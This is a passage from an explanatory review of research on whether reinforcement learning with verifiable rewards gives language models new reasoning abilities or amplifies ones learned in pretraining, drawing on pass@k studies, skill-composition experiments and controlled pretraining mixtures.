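The comparison is uneven, though, because the distilled model learned from complete solutions by a far larger model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas the reward-trained one learned only which of its own answers were right. DeepSeek-R1 had also been through a large reinforcement learning run, so some of what the distilled model learned may have come from that training.

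### Lucky answers

A model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that has worked out half the problem can guess much better. A high pass@1024 on the AIME is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless someone checks the reasoning in the solutions.

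Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions, choosing problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and at least one valid solution for 24 of them, while the trained model had valid solutions for 23 out of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that looked guessable, which left 18 of 30, and the curves still crossed on those 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six.

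Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a much larger scale. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its reward-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, using CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model couldn't have memorised because they were published after its training data ended.

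On two other benchmarks, MATH500 and AMC 2023, the trained model differed little from the base model, because the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It checked each chain of thought several times, and the gap between the base model and the reward-trained model remained whether they required one approval, a majority or all of them. Repeated checks reduce random errors but don't correct a consistent bias. The judge had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning, and a base model may skip steps that a reward-trained model writes out. If the judge rejected valid but terse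 solutions, the base model would look worse than it is. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on hard problems by hand and found it fairly reliable.

They also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it only rewards answers. Suppose a share $p$ of rollouts contain valid reasoning, and that valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$ (here not the KL coefficient). In a large group, the average advantages are

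$$A_{\text{valid}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{flawed}}=\frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 20\%$, $\alpha = 90\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, valid reasoning gets +1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36. Training therefore makes valid reasoning more common on that prompt.

The proof applies to any property that correlates with correct answers. Wen and colleagues replace "valid" with "long" in it to explain why responses get longer. They acknowledge that GRPO will also reinforce a flawed habit if it produces correct answers. In their training run, accuracy on the easier training questions approached 100% after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

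The proof describes amplification, because it requires some rollouts to contain valid reasoning before training. The experiment is stronger evidence that training goes beyond amplification, because it suggests that on some AIME problems the trained model can find a valid solution in 1,024 attempts and the base model can't.

Lucky guesses can't explain the crossing curves in programming, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. But the programming evidence is also mixed. Wen and colleagues report that the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another reward-trained model, found gains in pass@k up to $k = 1{,}024$, including a lasting lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench.

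### Longer training

*ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", argues that the reward-trained models may not have trained for long enough. According to Wen and colleagues, it reports that new reasoning patterns emerged, and suggests that earlier experiments covered a single domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. It also acknowledges some loss of pass@k. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes ProRL's gains as coming mainly in domains where the starting model was weak.

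Yue and colleagues found the opposite trend when they followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. It trained on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, and they tested it on those and on 821 others from the same collection:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
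| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell with more training, possibly because the model kept seeing the same problems. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, when nearly all the loss of coverage on new problems occurred, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, which suggests that the model was mostly learning the training problems themselves. R1-Zero had about 12 times as many rollouts in total but went through its questions fewer than two times.

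The table therefore shows what happens when a model is trained for too long on a small set of problems. It doesn't show what a long run on varied problems would do. The early losses were also small. After 150 steps, coverage of new problems had fallen by 0.8 points, or about seven problems out of 821, and on MATH500 the trained model was a point ahead of the base model at $k = 256$. The crossing is common but not universal, since Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, slightly beat the base model at $k = 256$ on all three problem sets.

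### How many attempts count

Whether a model "cannot solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it gets, since every response has some positive probability. A natural choice is the number of attempts each problem gets during training. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, 29 passes with 8 rollouts each gave every training problem about 230 rollouts. Pass@256 therefore roughly measures how many problems would have produced at least one success to reinforce if the model had not changed during training. If a model fails a problem in 256 attempts before training and solves it easily afterward, it probably learned to do so from practice on other problems.

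Users of the model care about a much smaller $k$. In the invented example, the base model needs 20 attempts to match the trained model's 63%, and the user needs a way to recognise the correct one. Unit tests can sometimes identify it. For most mathematics problems outside a benchmark, nobody knows the answer in advance, so one right answer among 19 wrong ones is of little use.

The same results also show that amplification alone could take reinforcement learning much further, even if the base model does set a ceiling. After 150 steps of GRPO, the model solved 25% of new problems on the first attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. On that test, all six algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's first-attempt score and the base model's score within 256 attempts.

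### Starting before fine-tuning

The effect of the reward may also depend on the training that came before it. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, researchers at Harvard pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints during the run, and trained each one further in different ways. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, with up to 32 attempts per problem.

In one study, applying GRPO directly to a checkpoint substantially raised both pass@1 and pass@32. At a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When SFT came first, pass@32 rose during SFT and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising. The study concludes that this loss of coverage comes from the earlier SFT stage. On this account, a model that has already learned solutions to the training questions has little left to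 discover, so the reward can only refine those solutions.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found crossing curves in mathematics with models that had skipped SFT. Two differences could reconcile the results. The Harvard researchers stopped at 32 attempts, while the crossings often came later. In the invented example, the trained model is still ahead at 16 attempts, and with a weaker base model the crossing would come even later. Qwen2.5 was also a far stronger starting point than a 1B checkpoint. Its pretraining may have included many worked solutions, which would make it more like a model that had been through SFT, but its developers haven't published enough about the data for outsiders to check.

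From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, direct reinforcement learning reached about the same pass@32 as SFT alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The reward therefore took the model no further than worked solutions did, though reaching that level from final answers alone is still notable. When SFT used about 23 different solutions per question instead of one, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32.

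Some of the measured gain may come from learning the task format. The untrained checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models got none. At the earliest checkpoints, some runs did not improve, and the 18% comes from those that did. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than SFT with the original pretraining data. The researchers leave open whether any of this holds for the largest models.

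### New solutions and forgotten ones

Nguyen and colleagues separated the two effects that pass@k combines. They suspected that reinforcement learning is subject to a *primacy bias*, meaning that a model relies too heavily on what it learned first. The model would then improve on problems that fit its existing skills and neglect those that require it to change.

They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that had already been through fine-tuning. A first GRPO run on the MATH training set showed them how difficult each problem was. They discarded the problems that this run never solved and sorted the rest by success rate. They then went back to the starting model and trained separate copies on the easy problems, the hard ones or the full set. After 512 steps, pass@128 was:

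| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems or on the full set lowered coverage on every benchmark, while training on hard problems roughly preserved it. The gains over the starting model are too small to mean much, since 0.2 points on MATH500 is a single problem and there was only one run per setting. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems again reduced coverage less than training on the full set, but coverage on OlympiadBench still fell from 61.0% to 57.8%.

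When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on problems the starting model had never solved. The model was solving more of those problems while forgetting how to solve some it had previously solved. The overall score fell because the benchmarks contained many more problems that the starting model could already solve.

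Part of that rise could come from how the problems were chosen. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem can easily fail it in one set of 128 attempts and solve it in the next, without any training. But this luck would be the same at every stage of training, so it can't produce a steady rise, and the model trained on the full set did not improve in the same way. The result therefore supports the idea that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve if training focuses on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

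Nguyen and colleagues tested the primacy bias directly on handwritten digit recognition, where they could control the pretraining. They pretrained a small network on uneven data, in which the most common digit made up about 40% of the examples and the rarest under 3%, and then applied GRPO with a reward for correct labels. Coverage shrank when the training data was easy or balanced. When the data was mostly rare digits, coverage first improved and then declined as the network got worse at the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such loss. But with only ten possible answers, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so that network had rewards to learn from at the start. A language model with random weights would have none, so skipping pretraining would not be a way to avoid the bias.

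If this account is right, it explains why ProRL and Yue and colleagues reached different conclusions. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has little to forget, so the score mostly reflects new solutions. On standard mathematics benchmarks, a well-trained base model already solves most problems within a few hundred attempts, so even a little forgetting can lower the score more than new solutions raise it.

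## How reinforcement learning combines skills learned earlier

On public benchmarks, outsiders rarely know which skills a model learned in pretraining, so they can't easily tell composition from amplification. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks in which they control what the model knows:

1. They invent a few simple operations and teach the model each one separately.
2. They withhold examples that combine the operations, and check that the model can carry out each one alone.
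3. They apply reinforcement learning to problems that need a short combination.
4. They test the model on combinations, or longer chains, that it never met in training.

### Functions of functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that change strings of text. Suppose one function reverses a string and another adds an x at the end. Reversing "abc" first gives "cbax", while adding the x first gives "xcba", so the model has to work out the first function's result and then use it as the second function's input.

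Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned individual functions through next-token training. Reinforcement learning on pairs of these functions then taught it to combine pairs it had not seen. The reinforcement learning included no chains of three functions, but the model's accuracy on them rose from near zero to about 30%, and its accuracy on chains of four rose to about 15%. Next-token training on the same data produced no such gain, so seeing combinations does not by itself explain the improvement.

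After practising combinations of string functions, the model could also combine operations in a different task without practising combinations there, as long as it already knew the single operations. This suggests that it had learned something general about carrying a result from one step to the next.

Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions alone became very good at them but still failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough for combinations.

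*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems, so that the answer to one became part of the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on the joined problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78% compared with 58%. Practice at combining therefore helps, but since these models could already solve many such chains, the result doesn't establish that they lacked the ability before.

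The comparison with supervised training is less clear-cut in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025). On the hardest kind of test, Llama-3.2-1B scored 10% after SFT on combined problems, and 37% after SFT on the separate skills followed by reinforcement learning on combined problems. But only the second model had any reinforcement learning. In another comparison, where both models had reinforcement learning, the one that started from separate skills scored slightly lower on questions with two or three steps and higher on those with four or five. At five steps it scored 67% and the other model 47%, but these scores may be based on very few questions, since they match 10/15 and 7/15.

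One objection to Yuan and colleagues' experiment is that Llama may have already learned to combine functions during pretraining, since its data presumably contained plenty of code in which one function calls another. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that in a large pretrained model, it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills or amplified a habit of combining them that it already had.

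*Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chained together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When SFT included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when SFT included no chains, even though the model could do every part. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

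### Two operations on five digits

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that such results differ because the models start from different states, and tests this with a very small task. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. Operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 12345 becomes 42345. In each problem, the model must apply two to four operations in a given order, including at least one F and one G. F followed by G turns 12345 into 53451, while G followed by F gives 23454. The reward requires every intermediate string and the final string to be correct.

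Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then applied the same GRPO procedure to all of them, with 150 updates and three random seeds. The table shows pass@1 on 150 held-out problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
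| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out combination in 64 attempts per problem. Two of them stayed at zero after reinforcement learning. Gemma reached 48% because, according to the training logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples each before reinforcement learning.

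If each of those six prompts produced exactly one success, Gemma's success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there was a 64% chance that all 9,600 samples on the held-out problems would fail, so the zero in the table was weak evidence that Gemma could not combine the operations. A few lucky rollouts apparently determined whether Gemma made no progress or solved half the problems.

One hundred examples of combinations were enough for reinforcement learning to work in all three models that knew both operations. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so the model could solve more problems within 64 attempts. With 300 examples, pass@64 was already 89% before reinforcement learning, which mostly improved pass@1.

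Only 22 orders of two to four operations use both F and G. If the 100 examples covered all lengths, they could have included each order about four times. In that case, the held-out problems may have tested new digit strings more than new combinations.

### Three starting states

Qu sorts tasks by two measurements on the starting model. *Full-solution support* asks whether the model's effective support includes complete correct solutions. *Primitive coverage* asks whether the model can carry out each required step when someone gives it the right input and names the operation. Together they define three regimes:

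| Regime | Single steps | Complete solutions | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Turn up in samples | An outcome reward |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare or absent | Examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for steps |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing | Very rare or absent | More training on the missing skill |

If a model solves a task but fails tests of the individual steps, Qu takes this as a reason to doubt the tests. The model may be using a different method, or it may have memorised the answers.

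Qu proposes testing whether combining skills is the bottleneck by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If a model does each step well in isolation, but fails when it starts from the beginning and succeeds when it starts halfway through, it probably has trouble organising the steps.

The classification offers a plausible way to reconcile Yuan and colleagues' result with that of *Select and Improve*. The models in both studies already knew the individual skills. Yuan and colleagues' Llama may have occasionally combined them correctly, giving the reward something to reinforce, while the model in *Select and Improve* may have done so too rarely. Nobody has checked this explanation by measuring both starting models in the same way.

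One row of Qu's table fits the scheme badly. Models that saw G only inside 300 combinations could use it in a chain but scored between 0% and 1% when asked to apply it alone, which should make them acquisition-limited. Reinforcement learning still raised them to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage has predictive value beyond that of full-solution support. The boundaries between regimes also depend on thresholds that nobody has a principled way to choose, and real mathematics problems can be split into steps in many ways.

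### From ten operations to twenty

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the models' supervised training, whereas Qu controlled only the last part. They generated arithmetic problems from graphs of quantities that depend on one another, then wrote the problems as stories, for example about animals in a zoo. They set the difficulty by the number of operations.

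One study pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In testing, a solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

| Test problems | Base model, 128 attempts | After reinforcement learning |
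|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | pass@1 rises, pass@128 doesn't, whatever the training range |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for composition, because neither pretraining nor that run of reinforcement learning included problems with 15 or more operations. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 42% in pass@128. The gains vanished when reinforcement learning used problems that the model had already mastered or that were far beyond its ability. Problems between these extremes, at what they call the *edge of competence*, are hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough that it sometimes solves them.

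Zhang and colleagues think much of the dispute over pass@k arises because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which feature heavily in pretraining, so coverage had little room to grow. Yuan and colleagues make the same criticism of the pass@k evidence. On the other side of the dispute, Zhang and colleagues cite Yuan's group and Sun and colleagues (2025), and they regard Sun's work as clear evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies for complex families of problems.

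Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a basic skill is missing. In pretraining, the model saw long problems in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds at every length. When the second kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to learn to solve its problems from the reward. At 1%, the short examples were enough for the model to learn to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. On the harder problems, many of its correct solutions were structured differently from those it had learned in the first kind of story.

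A model could solve longer problems by repeating a familiar pattern, without combining skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated greater length from new kinds of combination using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree. The expression (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) is balanced because each half has one operation, while 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) is heavy on the right.

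After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they had never practised, which repetition alone wouldn't explain. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on right-heavy trees even when the depth was the same, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to write "3 +" before it has worked out what goes in the bracket that follows.

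### Better steps make longer chains

Reinforcement learning can help a model solve longer problems without teaching it anything about combining skills. As in the curriculum example, the chance of solving a problem is the product of the accuracies of its steps. If practice on 12-operation problems raises accuracy per operation from 60% to 95%, the success rate on 18-operation problems rises from about 0.01% to 40%.

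Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that new abilities can emerge when reinforcement learning makes a model more accurate at individual steps. In their example, a model completes a five-step problem 0.24% of the time if it gets each step right 30% of the time, and 17% of the time if it gets each step right 70% of the time. They call the rapid fall in success rate as problems get longer a *multiplicative barrier*.

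The experiments used four invented systems of symbols. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, a state is three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained with GRPO only on single combinations of two elements, with 12,800 training problems in total. The test problems required two to five operations.

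Of the test problems that a starting model failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and these problems averaged about 60%. For the trained models and the Qwen starting models, accuracy on whole problems closely tracked the product of the accuracies on the separate steps.

Yuan and colleagues, *OMEGA* and Qu all found that skill at single operations wasn't enough, which seems to contradict this result. But a model can fail on a chain either because it makes mistakes within steps or because it doesn't pass results correctly from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues' tests asked for the value of an expression such as a ⊕ b ⊕ c, and an instruction-tuned model probably already knows that it can work through one from left to right. If so, it only needed to get better at the individual steps. Qu's models had nearly perfect steps, so the product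 formula would have predicted near-certain success, but they scored zero.

The evidence for emergence also has some gaps. More than three quarters of the previously unsolved problems did not reach the 12.5% threshold. Training rewards started near zero, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the notation or the answer format. A model with a 0.24% success rate, as in the paper's own example, has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

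During training, Llama and Gemma improved greatly on operations they had been bad at but got noticeably worse at some they had mastered. Qwen lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the objective, which rewards average performance over all problems without requiring the model to stay good at any particular one.

### When a reward favours the right steps

Wang and colleagues explain how better steps help a model that already knows how to arrange them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the steps are fixed and the model has to learn when to use each one. The paper's idealised model picks one skill from a set at each step, and training changes only the probabilities of these choices.

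For a given skill at a given step, they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model picks this skill here})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model picks another skill here})}$$

The average change in the skill's score is provably proportional to $1-1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is above zero. Here $\rho$ is the success rate of solutions that use the skill at this point, divided by the success rate of those that don't. If these rates are 6% and 4%, then $\rho = 1.5$ and training favours the skill, even though most solutions that use it fail. If $\rho$ is below one, training suppresses the skill, even if it belongs to the only method that always works.

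Suppose that throughout training the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$, and every wrong skill has a ratio below one. Then the number of updates needed grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, multiplied by $1+1/\alpha$. It also grows quickly if the model starts with a low probability of picking the right skills.

The size of $\alpha$ depends on the problem. In one example, each wrong step leaves a chance $\lambda$ of still reaching the right answer, and $\alpha$ is at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ however long the solution is. With $\lambda = 50\%$, choosing correctly at any step at least doubles the chance of success.

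Parity is much harder to learn when the rules are hidden, meaning that only some of the bits count towards the answer and the model has to discover which. A single wrong decision about which bits count makes the answer no better than a coin flip, so a correct decision helps only if every other decision is also correct. For 20 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, $\rho$ exceeds one by only about two millionths, and the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the number of bits.

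The theorem doesn't count the attempts needed to find successes, because the procedure keeps sampling until it has a correct solution for each prompt. If a model picks the right skill 30% of the time at each step of a 20-step problem, and a wrong step has a 50% chance of doing no harm, its success rate is $0.65^{20}$, or about one in 5,500. In the hidden parity problem, by contrast, half of all attempts receive a reward, but the rewards contain almost no information about which steps were right.

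A poor base model can also lead training to the wrong solution. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1 twice always earns the reward. Writing 2 twice earns it only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers never do. If the model writes each 1 with probability $p$, an answer that begins with 1 succeeds with probability $p$, and one that begins with 2 succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. For $p = 20\%$, these are 20% and 40%, so training favours 2 and ends at a success rate of 50%. If $p$ is above one third, training reaches 100%. Both models have a nonzero probability of writing 1 twice before training, so that is not enough here to ensure that training finds the best solution.

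The theory assumes that each choice at each position has its own adjustable weight, so learning at one step doesn't affect any other. Real networks share weights, and the transfer that Yuan and colleagues observed depends on this sharing. Barzilai and colleagues leave open how to measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model.

### Shortcuts that appear late

Abdulsalam and colleagues recorded how a new procedure develops during training. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar. A rule such as b → dff lets the model expand b into dff, or contract dff back into b. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of these single steps. The researchers then used GRPO to reward the model for contracting a long string to a particular symbol. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could earn it with illegal steps.

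Responses were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if `ae` contracts to `c` and `bc` contracts to `a`, the model could replace `bae` with `a` directly, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a *macro contraction*. A *parallel contraction* applies two unrelated rules at once.

On the two hardest groups of problems, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The improvement came late, so a shorter run would have seemed only to amplify solutions the starting model could already produce. Successful solutions mostly used single rules at first. Macro contractions began to spread around step 5,000 and overtook single rules around step 12,500, and parallel contractions became common after that.

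They compared this with *rejection fine-tuning*, which, like STaR, trains only on the model's own correct solutions. The model trained this way improved faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the grammar's rules.

The difference between rejection fine-tuning and GRPO can come from the failed rollouts. Take a group of 16 rollouts with 4 successes and 12 failures, and suppose an illegal shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning imitates the successes, including the two with the shortcut. GRPO compares successes with failures. Since the shortcut appears in 50% of successes and 75% of failures, the net effect of the update is to make it less likely, without any information about which step was illegal.

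The shortcuts became common only if the pretraining text often contained several contractions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model on a dataset with a similar total number of contractions but fewer consecutive ones, it rarely developed shortcuts. Learning the individual rules was therefore not enough to produce shortcuts, much as in Qu's experiment.

They repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with circuits of logic gates, after SFT had taught it to remove one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four groups of 40, ordered by increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. The model also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, since "Y xor Y" is always false.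 No example had shown this shortcut and no training problem had required it, yet the model applied it correctly on 7 of 9 test circuits.

The length limit made these problems hard. With more room, the starting model might have solved many of them one gate at a time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure than that it can make a previously unsolvable kind of problem solvable.

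### Does a new combination count as a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues count a combination of existing skills as a new skill, because people also acquire skills by combining simpler ones. Someone who can multiply single digits and add still has to learn long multiplication, which most teachers would call a new skill. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a different criterion. They hold that a model lacks the ability to solve a problem if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. A critic could answer that the model already had every component skill and some chance of combining them.

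The answer changes with the definition, even for the same experiment:

| What makes an ability new? | Gemma on F and G | Five steps, each 30% reliable | Shortcuts in the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No success before in 64 attempts per test problem | New | Usually new | New on the hardest problems |
| No success before in a million attempts | Not new | Not new | Unknown |
| It needs a basic operation the model lacked | Not new | Not new | Not new |
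| It works on problems longer than those in reward training | Not tested | New | New |

The third criterion would exclude almost everything in mathematics, since long proofs consist of simple inferences. A budget close to the one used in training is again the natural choice for finding out what reinforcement learning adds in practice, along with a test on problems outside the training set.

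## How pretraining data decide which behaviours are amplified

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short Python program, followed it with the output 10.816653826391969, and concluded that the answer was $3\sqrt{13}$. Every digit of that output is correct, although the model could not run Python and generated the output token by token.

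Pretraining text can supply three things that went into this answer: *knowledge* (the distance formula), a *procedure* (subtract the coordinates, square, add, take the root and simplify) and a *habit of expression* (writing mathematics as code). An outcome reward reinforces all three at once. Which behaviours training amplifies therefore depends on which ones tend to accompany correct answers in a particular base model, so the same reinforcement learning method can have very different effects on two models.

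### Models pretrained on a known mixture

To know exactly what their models had learned from, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked problems:

| Dataset | Problems | Who wrote the solutions | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | Code |
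| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Code |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Prose |

Each dataset has its own tags and formatting, so Zhao and colleagues could tell which one a response imitated. They then trained the models on GSM8K with PPO and an outcome reward.

A small model pretrained on all three sets switched to TinyGSM's format within one pass over the questions, and its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and pass@64 held steady, while pass@1 ended up about the same.

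One format took over in every mixture, but it wasn't always the most common or the most accurate one:

| Model | Worked problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
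| 1B | All three | Prose least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Prose |

In the second row, training settled on the worse format, and the model ended up less accurate than the one in the first row. In the simplest account of reward training, each of two formats has a fixed accuracy, and the odds always shift towards the more accurate one. That account doesn't fit the last two rows, most likely because accuracy within each format changed during training. A format that starts behind can win if the model improves at it faster. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had enough capacity to answer well in prose, while the smaller one relied on simpler, more predictable code. The larger model did finish with the higher accuracy.

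Reinforcement learning also changed stylistic details within a single format. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly copied the question into a comment at the top of its program, as TinyGSM does. It also settled on one kind of quotation mark for that comment, although this choice can't affect the arithmetic.

To check for gains beyond formatting, Zhao and colleagues took the 1B models that had trained on GSM8K and tested them on the harder problems in MATH-500:

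| Worked problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the score by 28.6 points before reinforcement learning, nearly three times as much as reinforcement learning then added. Many OpenMathInstruct2 problems resemble those in MATH, so the dataset probably supplied knowledge of the relevant problem types as well as a style. Models pretrained on it also gained more points from reinforcement learning, although the TinyGSM model improved more in relative terms, doubling its score. On recent AIME problems, pass@1 barely improved for any mixture.

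The choice of algorithm mattered less. GRPO also converged on one format, though less stably than PPO. Expert iteration, a method related to STaR, changed the mixture of formats only slightly, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues restarted training from the base model in every round.

### Checking, backtracking and wrong answers

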